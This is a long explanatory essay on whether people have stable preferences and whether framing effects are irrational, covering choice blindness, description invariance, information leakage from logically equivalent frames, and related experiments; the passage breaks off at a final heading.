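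The evidence that bears most directly on preferences comes from choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately in only about 13 percent of these trials. Some of the others gave reasons that could not have explained their choice, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none. In a 2013 study, Hall and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political survey before a Swedish election. Participants noticed at most 22 percent of the changes, and many argued for positions they had not taken.

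Critics have questioned the extent of this blindness. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had made up their minds. With this help, they detected the swap 80 percent of the time. This suggests people had more information about their choices than they normally used.

The experiment also does not establish Chater's conclusion. Someone who cannot say why she chose a face, or who forgets which one she chose, may still have preferred it when she chose it. To show that she had no preference, an experimenter would have to show that she would not reliably choose the same face again if nobody had interfered. Even then, her lack of preference between two strangers' photographs would be little evidence about whether she prefers her own children to her neighbours'.

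Chater thinks people are often consistent because they follow precedents set by their earlier thoughts and actions. Johansson, Hall, Chater and others found in 2014 that people who had been tricked about their choice later tended to prefer the face they had originally rejected, much as Ariely's participants stuck to their first price. But this explanation implies some of what Chater denies. If someone has chosen tea over coffee every morning for years, and remembering this makes her choose it again, then something that existed before she was asked today helps to explain her answer. Whether that counts as a preference depends on what an attitude is, which choice blindness cannot settle.

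### Discovered and inherent preferences

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed a more moderate position in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). He contrasts two assumptions that researchers make. One is that people have articulated values, meaning ready answers to whatever a researcher asks. The other is that people have only a few basic values and must derive answers to specific questions from them. Fischhoff thinks people are most likely to have articulated values on familiar matters that they have had the time and motivation to think through.

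By this standard, most of the experiments above asked questions for which people were likely to construct their preferences. Hardly anyone has practice in pricing an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points, setting a payment for listening to a shrill tone or choosing between programmes for 600 people expected to die. The results are weaker evidence about how people choose between tea and coffee. Wine and keyboards are more ordinary, but people may have articulated values about which they like better without having them about what each is worth in dollars.

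Fischhoff's distinction also affects how researchers should ask people about their values. Researchers who wrongly assume that people already have articulated values may record a precise number that means very little, but those who help people think an issue through may influence the answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accept that influence in surveys about the value of the environment. They want survey designers to behave "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value".

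Plott, whose own experiment had failed to eliminate preference reversals, offered a different defence of stable preferences in 1996. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people facing a new kind of decision act impulsively and make systematic errors, but they find out what they want through practice, feedback and incentives. Inconsistent first answers would then reflect inexperience rather than a lack of preferences. Slovic reports some support for this. Two teams eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

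But people who lose money whenever they contradict themselves have a reason to become consistent whether or not they discover anything. A better test is whether people who start from different answers end up with the same one. Ariely and colleagues asked people a question that mentioned either 10 cents or $1, then had them bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid to listen to the tone. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the groups that had started high stayed high, earning an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents in the groups that had started low. In the wine experiment, too, people's prices moved towards those of the others in their trading group. Participants seem to have learned from each other what to ask, rather than discovered a value of their own. However, nine rounds in a laboratory is very little experience, and Plott's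 hypothesis may be more accurate for things that people buy all their lives.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had helped to develop the constructive view, argued in 2008 that his colleagues had taken it too far. His paper, *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, defends what he calls inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things, including things a person has never come across. These dispositions do not depend on how a shop or an experimenter presents the options. A customer may pick the medium pillow only because it is displayed between a soft one and a firm one, but the display does not determine whether she will sleep well on it.

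In a reply published alongside the paper, James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne argued that constructed preferences can be stable, because people who construct an answer from the same materials in the same way will keep reaching the same answer. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since an inherent liking for firm pillows could be one of those materials. Simonson's harder problem is testing his claim. If a customer turns out to love a new product, he can easily say that she had a dormant preference for it, but it is hard to show that the experience did not create one.

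Still, his distinction shows a limit of the framing experiments. A shopper can take both pillows home and find out which one she sleeps better on, whatever the label said. People who answer the disease problem never experience the outcome they choose, so the experiment can show only how they respond to the descriptions.

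## Must a rational person treat equivalent descriptions alike?

If people can respond only to descriptions, it matters whether they are at fault when equivalent descriptions lead them to different answers. Tversky and Kahneman thought so in 1986. Their argument starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a person picks the option whose outcomes are worth most to her on average. Tversky and Kahneman trace the theory to four main principles and rank them by how hard they are to reject:

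- Cancellation: ignore any circumstance in which the options would turn out the same. Many theorists reject this.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. This is open to question, for instance if the value of an option depends on what the person had to give up for it.
- Dominance: if one option is better in some circumstance and at least as good in all the others, choose it.
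- Invariance: treat equivalent descriptions alike.

Tversky and Kahneman regard dominance and invariance as essential to rational choice. Invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to the same preference. They offer little direct argument for it because they think it is so basic that theorists rarely state it. A theory that treats a gamble as a list of prizes and probabilities already assumes invariance, since every accurate description of the gamble produces the same list.

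When experiments showed that people violate cancellation and transitivity, some theorists weakened their accounts of rational choice to fit the behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman think theorists cannot give up invariance in the same way, because a theory without it would no longer be an account of rational choice. But people violate invariance too, so Tversky and Kahneman conclude that no theory can be both "normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

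Expertise does not seem to protect people from framing effects. In one experiment, participants chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery kills 10 of every 100 patients during or soon after the operation, while radiation kills none during treatment. After five years, 34 of every 100 surgery patients are alive, compared with 22 of every 100 radiation patients. Only 18 percent of participants chose radiation when they read how many patients live, and 44 percent did when they read how many die. The effect was as large among experienced physicians as among clinic patients.

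Tversky and Kahneman also show how such inconsistency can cost people money. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. In one, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. 73% made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they won or lost. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) offered 86 other people the two combined gambles directly, and all of them chose the better one.

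This example is more persuasive than an appeal to intuition, because people who want money can see that they have thrown $10 away. But it does not show that anyone makes a mistake in the disease problem, because neither programme is better in every circumstance and someone who reads only one version makes only one choice. McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can add up to an error, but doubt that many situations outside the laboratory are arranged precisely enough for this to happen.

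### What the person knows

The philosopher Sarah Fisher thinks researchers have been too quick to accuse people of violating invariance, because they have not stated the principle carefully enough. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, develops it through five versions, which in simplified form are:

1. A person evaluates the same object in the same way under different descriptions.
2. She may make an exception if she does not know that the descriptions share an object.
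3. Her ignorance excuses her only if she thinks the descriptions might refer to different objects, and the differences between those objects would justify different evaluations.
4. What counts is how she interprets the descriptions at the time she makes the evaluation.
5. She may also make an exception if she thinks the object's context might differ between the descriptions, in a way that would justify different evaluations.

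The first version applies only to someone who knows everything. "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for the same Roman orator, so a perfectly informed and rational person cannot rate Cicero's oratory above Tully's. But a history student might admire Cicero's speeches against Catiline, be unimpressed by Tully's legal defences, and not know that they are the same man. The student is ignorant rather than inconsistent, so Fisher adds an exception for ignorance.

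That exception is too generous. Suppose a customer tries on several dresses, the last of which is yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy. A shop assistant then asks how well it fitted, calling it either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". If she would rate the fit higher on hearing the brand name, she isn't excused by not knowing that they are the same dress, because she has tried it on and the brand name gives her no further information about the fit. The student, by contrast, believes that there were two orators and that one was better, which would be a good reason to rate them differently. Under the third version, therefore, ignorance excuses people only when it gives them a reason of this kind.

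The last two changes come from an example about a basketball player who made 40% of his shots and therefore missed 60%. People rate him more highly when they read that he made 40% than when they read that he missed 60%. Some of them might take "made 40%" to mean that he made at least 40%, and "missed 60%" to mean that he missed at least 60%. On that reading, the first description allows for a better player than the second does, so people who rate him differently are not contradicting themselves. How often people read numbers this way is disputed, but the example shows why Fisher thinks the principle has to allow for how people interpret descriptions.

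Even if everyone takes the percentages as exact, a speaker's choice to say "made" might suggest that 40% is good compared with other players. The player's record is the same under both descriptions, but the listener has reason to form different beliefs about the other players. Fisher's final version allows for this by mentioning the context.

Fisher concludes that many framing effects may not violate the principle of invariance, and that experimenters should find out what participants take a description to mean before calling them irrational. She also argues that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's proposal to abandon invariance in many contexts is premature until someone has shown that people violate a well-formulated version of the principle.

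This is sensible advice, but the exceptions may excuse too much. Fisher acknowledges that people can fail to work out what follows from their beliefs. Someone who reads that 600 people are at risk and that exactly 200 will be saved has enough information to work out that 400 will die. If she never does the subtraction, it is unclear whether she counts as not knowing that the two descriptions are equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman think people generally fail to convert descriptions into a common form, so if that failure is an excuse, many of the violations they had in mind could stop counting as violations.

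### When are two options the same?

If options count as different whenever their descriptions differ, no option has two descriptions, and nobody can violate description invariance. This is a problem for an easier way to excuse a framing effect, which is to say that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe different options. On that view, someone who picks the first over the gamble, and the gamble over the second, has not changed her mind.

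People could use the same trick to avoid violating other principles. The drinker who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea might say that tea is a different option when the alternative is cocoa. Her preferences would then no longer form a circle, although her choices would stay the same.

According to Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing* (2016), the philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes count as the same if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. A difference between outcomes therefore matters only if it could justify a preference.

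If the numbers in the disease problem are exact, Broome's proposal implies that the two descriptions of the sure programme describe the same option. The programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead under either description, so if either fact is a reason to choose or reject it, it is a reason under both. This holds even for a participant who says she cares about rescuing people and not about condemning them. The wording could matter if it had effects of its own, for instance if an official had to announce the programme to frightened families in those words, but participants in the experiment have no such announcement to make.

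The dress example shows that the answer can depend on what the person is evaluating. The brand name cannot justify a higher rating for fit, but someone could reasonably pay more for the dress if she cares about owning a Givenchy. The basketball player is harder to classify. If his performance includes how he compares with other players, the two descriptions suggest different performances. If it consists only of the percentage of shots he made, the performance is the same and only the context differs. Fisher does not choose between these views. She words her final version so that, on either view, a listener who draws reasonable conclusions is not at fault.

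Grüne-Yanoff objects that Broome's proposal cannot help explain what rationality is, because we must already know which preferences are irrational to apply it, though he notes that Broome had other purposes. He also considers the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion of grouping options that are alike in all relevant information, but finds it hard to say clearly what makes information relevant. The economist Michael Bacharach concluded more generally that theorists cannot apply invariance until they have settled "what it is rational to care about".

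The circularity matters little in easy cases, since hardly anyone thinks the word "saved" is itself a reason to prefer a programme. But it weakens the idea that invariance is a neutral test. McKenzie and colleagues point out that consistency principles appeal to researchers because they seem to reveal bad choices without anyone having to know what the person wants. If Broome is right, researchers need some view of what is worth wanting before they can say that two answers conflict.

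### Letting the person decide

Tversky and Kahneman had a different solution, which Fisher calls the reflection test. If a person would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as describing the same problem, she should make the same choice under both, even when she sees only one of them and doesn't reflect. Kahneman explained in 2000 that with this "lenient form of invariance", researchers don't have to decide which descriptions are truly equivalent. They rely on the person's own judgment instead.

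Grüne-Yanoff asks who has to recognise the equivalence, and under what conditions. A participant who glances at two descriptions might change her mind about whether they are equivalent once someone explains the arithmetic.

Fisher objects that comparing two frames is a different task from responding to one. Someone who reads only that a player made 40% of his shots might take this to mean at least 40%. When she later sees "made 40%" next to "missed 60%", she may realise that the experimenter means both numbers exactly, and agree that the descriptions are equivalent. But her agreement applies to her new interpretation, so it does not show that her original rating was unreasonable. Fisher doubts that she would notice and report the change in interpretation, because people may not have that kind of access to how they interpret what they read.

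Fisher admits that this is speculative, and it is less convincing when a description leaves little room for interpretation. For example, the two-stage game with prizes of $30 and $45 has a stated 75% chance of ending and a 25% chance of continuing. Because these add up to 100%, both must be exact even if they are read as minimums. The objection still shows that researchers shouldn't automatically trust the later verdict over the earlier one.

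### What participants think of their own answers

Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people were typically puzzled when confronted with their conflicting answers to the disease problem. They still wanted to avoid risks when reading about lives saved and take them when reading about lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues note that Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for how many people reacted this way.

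In an early study, *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) had 31 psychology students answer both versions of nine problems, then showed them the versions together and asked whether people should treat them the same. On the disease problem, 65 percent had given different answers, but only 10 percent of all the students (about three people) thought the versions should be treated differently. Even if all three were among the 20 or so who had answered differently, 85 percent of that group thought they should not have. The 65 percent probably overstates how many really changed their minds, because students answered on a ten-point scale and any change counted.

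Nobody thought people should treat a petrol station's cash discount differently from a credit card surcharge. But most students said it was fine to pay different amounts for a beer to drink on the beach depending on whether it came from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery. Frisch calls such cases "pseudo framing effects", because people think the difference justifies a different response. The two beer stories, though, are not equivalent descriptions. The students seem to have been fairly good at telling a new wording from a new situation, which supports Tversky and Kahneman.

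Later results are less favourable to them. Frisch reported two more experiments in 1993. Among the people who answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69 percent in one experiment and 47 percent in the other said the versions should be treated the same. So about a third of them in one experiment and about half in the other did not think they had made an error.

McKenzie and colleagues describe three newer experiments in which they also presented arguments about invariance. They borrowed the idea from Slovic and Tversky, who suggested in 1974 that the better people understand a truly rational principle, the more readily they will accept it.

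In the first experiment, participants read about a patient considering a new treatment. Her doctor could say either that it cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, and a pie chart showed that these were equivalent. Before judging whether it would be a mistake for the patient to be influenced by the doctor's wording, some participants read an argument that it would be, because the facts are the same. Others read that doctors' wording can reveal what they think of a treatment, and the rest read both arguments or neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced, and the arguments made no significant difference.

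In the second, participants rated how lean ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, with the beef described once as 85% lean and once as 15% fat. Forty-five percent gave different ratings. They then saw the two descriptions together, with a note that only the wording differed, and 15 percent of all participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. Next, everyone rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, and rated this again after reading an argument for each side.

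| Participants | Reasonableness before the arguments | After the arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had rated the beef differently | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Had given the same rating | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |

Reading both sides therefore made people slightly more tolerant of inconsistency, and only 2 percent changed their ratings of the beef afterwards.

The third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem. Seventy-one percent chose the sure programme in the gain version and 55 percent in the loss version, and about 20 percent of people responded to the frame. Participants rated making different choices in the two versions at 0.4 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). Those who had chosen differently gave an average of 1.3, and the others gave 0.1. This time the argument against invariance was that a hard problem can have more than one reasonable answer,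 and that different descriptions may bring out different goals. Again, the arguments had almost no effect. These figures cover only the 53 percent of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question about the arguments.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that people consistently want to obey description invariance. That seems right, but the experiments give less support to the stronger claim that people reject it. Asking whether a patient should listen to her doctor's wording, or how beef compares with other beef, makes it especially natural to treat the wording as a clue. People who have just given two different answers also have a motive to call the difference reasonable. The choice blindness experiments suggest that people readily defend an answer they think is theirs, even when it isn't.

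The disease problem is the fairer test, and people seem divided on it. Some who defended different choices may have fully accepted that the programmes were the same. Someone can think that two descriptions are equivalent and that either choice is acceptable, so judging that "it is reasonable to answer differently" does not show that they see two different problems.

### Whether people correct themselves

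What people do when they can change their answers may be better evidence than their ratings of reasonableness. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that have tested whether people violate principles of rational choice by mistake or on purpose.

In one experiment, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly students, six principles stated as simple rules. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves, knowing they might be paid according to the result. They handed the choice to the rule about 85 percent of the time. They accepted deliberately perverse rules, such as preferring C to A because they preferred A to B and B to C, only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

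Participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 percent.

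The six principles did not include description invariance. The closest was a rule that someone who picks one lottery over another should always do so, and participants corrected 79 percent of their violations of it. But that rule does not settle when two descriptions present the same pair of lotteries, which is the question that framing raises. Participants could also fail to correct a violation without rejecting the principle. Ninety percent accepted dominance, which Tversky and Kahneman rank alongside invariance, yet they changed their choices to fit it in only 29 percent of the cases where they had violated it. They rejected dominance in 21 percent of those cases and mostly left the rest unresolved, perhaps because the conflict was hard to understand or they were tired.

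*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball 2020) reports an experiment that is closer to framing. In it, 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about retirement investments. They saw the same lotteries presented in different ways, such as in two stages or with the probabilities multiplied out. Students who had chosen inconsistently then saw both choices on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose the same option or different ones. They could then change one choice, both or neither.

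The 237 students who came to two sessions made a revision after 46.0 percent of inconsistent choices, compared with 1.9 percent of consistent choices that they had the same chance to revise. The rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent by the end of the second session, though inconsistencies did not decline when they depended on comparing an outcome with something that might have happened but didn't. The students may have taken the question as a hint that consistency was the right answer, as Benjamin and colleagues recognise, but they clearly did not change their choices just because they had the chance.

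This is the best evidence here that people often regard their sensitivity to wording as a mistake, at least when the wordings differ in how they lay out probabilities. The beef experiment's findings are closer to this result than the reasonableness ratings suggest. If everyone who changed a rating was among the 45 percent who had been inconsistent, up to a third of that group corrected themselves.

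Frisch asked in 1989 which of a person's two answers shows their true preference if they agree that the answers should match. Benjamin and colleagues assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer to what they would want after full deliberation. That may be so, but the doubt about markets that penalise preference reversals applies here too. A student who settles on the safer investment in both versions may have realised that she preferred it all along, or may have picked it just to make her answers agree.

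## Can logically equivalent descriptions convey different information?

People rated ground beef as leaner when they read "85% lean" than when they read "15% fat", and some of those who then defended the difference may have had a good reason. Someone may mention the fat in beef because there is a lot of it. A shopper who picks up on this has learned more than the percentage, and it is reasonable for her to use that information.

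McKenzie and colleagues have developed this thought into a defence of people who respond to frames. It has four steps:

1. Speakers do not choose between equivalent descriptions at random.
2. Their choice depends partly on background facts, such as how the beef compares with other beef, and on what they think of it.
3. Listeners infer these things from the wording, often without noticing that they do.
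4. What they infer bears on the judgment they have to make.

If all four steps hold, people who hear different frames have different information, so they can reasonably give different ratings. The speaker may be a doctor, a shop, an experimenter or someone typing a question into a chatbot. McKenzie and Sher use the term "information leakage" for what the speaker's choice of frame reveals.

### Two kinds of equivalence

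Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. By this standard, every statement has infinitely many equivalents. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty and, in an example from Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality*, twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. Speakers don't choose among these descriptions at random. If a speaker used the last one, her listener would wonder which other cup she meant.

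Logically equivalent descriptions may seem unable to convey different information. "The cup is a quarter full" and "the cup is three-quarters empty" each imply the other, so whatever follows from one also follows from the other. It seems, then, that a listener can't learn anything from one that she couldn't learn from the other.

Sher and McKenzie reply that this would be right if experimenters could give people the bare fact directly. Instead, a participant learns that somebody said "the cup is a quarter full", and she believes it because she trusts the speaker. Saying "a quarter full" is not equivalent to saying "three-quarters empty", since a speaker may say one and not the other, so people can draw different conclusions from the two.

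Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, propose a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. On this view, a framing effect can show that people are irrational only if the frames are information equivalent.

The standard can be stated as a condition on probabilities. Let C be a fact that bears on the judgment, for instance that a basketball player is above average. Frames "A" and "B" are information equivalent if, for every such fact,

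P(C | the speaker says "A") = P(C | the speaker says "B").

Suppose the speaker has to use one frame or the other, and the listener is unsure about C. By Bayes' theorem, hearing "A" multiplies the odds of C by

P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C).

Suppose speakers choose between two logically equivalent frames, "A" and "B". If they are more likely to say "A" when some other claim C is true than when it is false, hearing "A" makes C more probable and hearing "B" makes it less probable. The frames convey the same information about C only if speakers choose "A" equally often whether or not C is true.

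Take the player who made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. The numbers that follow are invented. A listener doesn't know whether 40% is good, so she thinks the player is equally likely to be above or below average. Speakers say "made 40%" of an above-average player 80% of the time and of a below-average player 50% of the time. Otherwise they say "missed 60%".

| | Player is above average | Player is below average | Total |
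| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker says "made 40%" | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Speaker says "missed 60%" | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.35 |

After hearing "made", she should put the probability that the player is above average at 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%. After hearing "missed", she should put it at 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%. If she would give an above-average player 7 out of 10 and a below-average player 3, her best estimate is about 5.5 after "made" and 4.1 after "missed". She would rate him less accurately, on average, if she ignored the wording.

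Hearing "missed" changes her beliefs more than hearing "made" does, because speakers in this example say "missed" 35% of the time and "made" 65% of the time. An unusual choice of words is better evidence than a routine one. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* discusses speakers' tendencies to mention the part that has grown and to mention the part that is larger than half. If most people would say "85% survive" because 85 is the bigger number, a patient should learn little from hearing it. A doctor who says "15% die" is going against that habit, which gives the patient more reason to take notice.

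### What speakers' choices depend on

Anyone can check logical equivalence by reasoning alone, but information equivalence depends on how people talk. Researchers therefore have to study speakers to find out whether it holds, as Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects*.

In 2003, McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson asked participants to describe a four-ounce cup filled to the two-ounce line. Participants were more likely to call it half full if it had started out empty, and half empty if it had started out full. Joyful Public Speaking (2018), a blog, reports that 88 percent said "half full" when the cup had been empty. Other participants, acting as listeners, were more likely to think the cup had once been full if they read "half empty". McKenzie and Nelson found the same patterns with medical treatments. Speakers were more likely to mention deaths when a treatment killed more patients than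 the alternative did, and listeners were more likely to infer that it did when the description mentioned deaths.

Psychologists call the cup's earlier level and the usual death rate "reference points" because speakers compare the present level with them. People apparently prefer to mention whatever there is more of than at the reference point.

One of Sher and McKenzie's 2006 experiments used descriptions that were neither good nor bad news, so it avoided the objection that people might say "half full" only because a cup filling up puts them in a cheerful mood. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and reported how often a colour came up. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted the dice, some of them towards the rare colour. When black and white came up three times each,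 participants were more likely to report the number of blacks if three was more than the die's sides would lead them to expect: 83 percent of those with one black side did so, compared with only 36 percent of those with five.

Sher and McKenzie also tested listeners, without asking them any questions about the speaker. They gave participants one full cup of water and one empty one. "Just to get things started", they asked them to pour water from one to the other, which left both half full, and then to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full. The same happened with cups that were a quarter or three-quarters full. Questionnaires afterwards suggested that participants had no idea what the experiment was about, so they were probably not puzzling over the experimenter's choice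 of words.

Speakers may not notice that an earlier state influences how they describe the current one. *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* (Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which people chose a description and explained their choice. When a story included how full the glass had been, some gave this as their reason. When the experimenters introduced the earlier level only as a prime, it still influenced the wording people chose, but almost nobody mentioned it.

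A speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. In an older experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people playing the role of a supervisor gave a larger budget to a research team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about either a brilliant team, with revolutionary successes and valiant failures, or a hopelessly incompetent team with the same success rate. Participants then described the team to a supervisor by completing sentences, one of which made them choose between reporting its successes and reporting its failures. They were much more likely to report successes if the team was brilliant.

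A supervisor who hears about 30 successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker admires the team, and Sher and McKenzie describe the positive frame as an implicit recommendation. But the two teams were exaggerated examples, and speakers probably reveal less of their opinion about a team they consider slightly better than average.

### Whether the inferences cause the effect

These experiments show that speakers' choices are informative and that listeners can use them, but not that this is why people rate the survival treatment or the lean beef more highly. Listeners might draw the inference but ignore it when giving their rating.

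Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tried to close this gap by splitting an ordinary framing experiment between different people. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team and reading a file about a high school player with a "quite unusual" record. The students had one of three roles:

- Controls read that the player made 40% of his shots or that he missed 60%, and rated how valuable he would be, on a scale from 0 to 10.
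- Modelers read the same files, but estimated how a typical high school player performs instead of rating this one.
- Recipients read that the player "made 40% of his shots and missed 60%". They also read one modeler's estimate, presented as a fact about typical players, and then gave a rating.

No recipient saw a one-sided description. Recipients differed systematically only in whether their estimate came from a modeler who had read "made" or one who had read "missed".

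| | Frame was "made 40%" | Frame was "missed 60%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls' rating of the player | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Modelers' estimate of shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% |
| Recipients' rating, by the frame their modeler had read | 5.50 | 4.46 |

Modelers who read "missed" estimated that typical players were better, which made this player look worse. When Leong and colleagues passed these estimates on, recipients' ratings differed by about one point, though they had all read the same description of the player. The frame itself had produced a gap of about one and a half points among the controls. Such inferences are apparently enough to create a framing effect.

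It is hard to say how much of the ordinary effect they account for. The effect, measured in Cohen's d, was 0.40 among recipients and 0.81 among controls, which suggests half. In rating points it was 1.04 and 1.51, which suggests two-thirds. The two measures differ because recipients had received very different estimates, so their ratings were more spread out. Leong and colleagues report that the two effects did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small for this to mean much. The gap among recipients could plausibly have been anything from 0.1 to almost 2 points.

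The modelers' estimates also call for some caution. Leong and colleagues left out eight modelers who had repeated the player's own percentage, and with those eight included, the difference between the frames fell just short of significance. The way they asked the question may also be flawed. Modelers who read "made" estimated the percentage of shots that a typical player makes, while those who read "missed" estimated the percentage he misses. The average answers were about 42 and 51, which add up to 93 rather than 100. People who guess a bit low whenever they are unsure would produce this pattern without inferring anything from the frame. The experiment with the glasses of water avoids this problem because nobody had to give a number.

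### What experts do

If people use the wording to work out what is typical, those who already know should rely on it less. Leong and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 364 people recruited online, part of which they advertised to fans of the NBA, the American professional basketball league. Participants imagined scouting for an NBA team and read about a player described as either making 60% of his free throws or missing 40%. Only 6 of the 122 players in the league's statistics that season did worse, but someone who doesn't follow basketball might not know that this is a very poor record. Everyone also rated a medical treatment, described as one that either 85% of patients survived or 15% did not, and took a six-question quiz about the NBA with ten seconds for each answer.

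The difference in ratings between the positive and negative frames, estimated from all participants' answers, depended on their score:

| | No quiz questions right | All six right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basketball player | 2.27 points | 0.56 points |
| Medical treatment | 2.46 points | 2.38 points |

People who knew about basketball were much less sensitive than others to how the file described a basketball player, but no less sensitive to how it described a treatment, so they were not just more careful readers. Their ratings were also at least as spread out as other people's, so a narrower spread doesn't explain the smaller gap.

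The result is suggestive but not very strong statistically (p = 0.036), and it differs between men and women. Women showed the expected pattern, while men showed no framing effect in the basketball problem, whatever their score. Leong and colleagues reply that knowledge can only reduce a framing effect that exists. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the wording had no effect on men who knew little about basketball.

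Another awkward case is that of the experienced physicians, who were as sensitive as clinic patients to the wording of lung cancer statistics. Leong and colleagues suggest that the scenario gave the physicians too little context to apply what they knew, and that even an expert may not know the typical figure for a particular treatment. This could well be right, but unless researchers measure what each physician knows about these figures, they can explain any framing effect among experts by saying that the experts didn't know enough.

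### Dynamic coherence

Description invariance is a static test because it checks only whether a person's answers under two frames match. McKenzie and colleagues think that when frames carry information, researchers should test for what they call dynamic coherence, which means that a person's preferences change in line with her beliefs. Researchers measure how the frame changes beliefs and how those beliefs change preferences, then check whether these two effects together account for how the frame changes preferences.

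In the basketball experiment, for example, the word "missed" raised the estimate for a typical player by seven percentage points, and higher estimates led to lower ratings. Together, these two effects predict a gap in the same direction as the one the controls showed, and of roughly the same size.

A person can pass the test and still have inaccurate beliefs. Someone who concluded from the word "missed" that the typical player never misses, and rated this one accordingly, would be dynamically coherent but badly wrong. The experiments on speakers therefore matter to the defence, because they provide evidence that listeners' conclusions tend to be true.

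McKenzie and colleagues extend the idea to defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. Countries that treat everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out have far higher rates of consent than countries where people must opt in. Defaults influence choices even when switching takes no more effort than staying, so laziness can't be the whole explanation. In a 2006 study, the researchers told some participants that policymakers had made organ donation the default, and told others that policymakers had made not donating the default. The first group was more likely to think that the policymakers approved of donation and were donors themselves. Other participants imagined setting their state's policy. Those who were willing to donate, or thought that people should, were much more likely to make donation the default.

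A default is therefore evidence of what policymakers think, and people treat it as such. However, the study did not test how much these inferences affect decisions to donate, since it did not pass one group's inferences on to others. Inferred advice probably explains part of the effect of defaults, along with effort and inertia.

The evidence is more complete for joint-separate reversals, in which people rank two options differently when they see them together than when they see each alone. In an experiment first devised by Christopher Hsee, participants propose salaries for two programmers applying for a job that uses an invented language called YT:

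| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade average | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Programs written in YT | 10 | 70 |

People who see only one candidate offer more to A, but people who see both offer more to B. This looks like a violation of procedure invariance. Hsee explained it by proposing that people give unfamiliar attributes more weight when they can compare them.

But someone who sees only A can't tell whether ten programs is a lot. She may guess that it is about normal, in which case A's good grades decide the matter. If she also sees B, who has written seven times as many, ten looks like very few. Sher and McKenzie tested this explanation in 2014 with modelers and recipients. Modelers saw one candidate or both and estimated the average and range of experience with YT, and their estimates varied greatly with what they had seen. Leong and colleagues report that giving these estimates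 to recipients was enough to reproduce the reversal, even though each recipient evaluated only one candidate.

The same explanation is harder to apply to the people who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. They knew every prize and probability in both tasks, so it is not obvious what they could have learned about the bets from being asked for a price. Dynamic coherence is a useful explanation mainly when people lack information that the context can supply.

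### Frames that the experimenter picks at random

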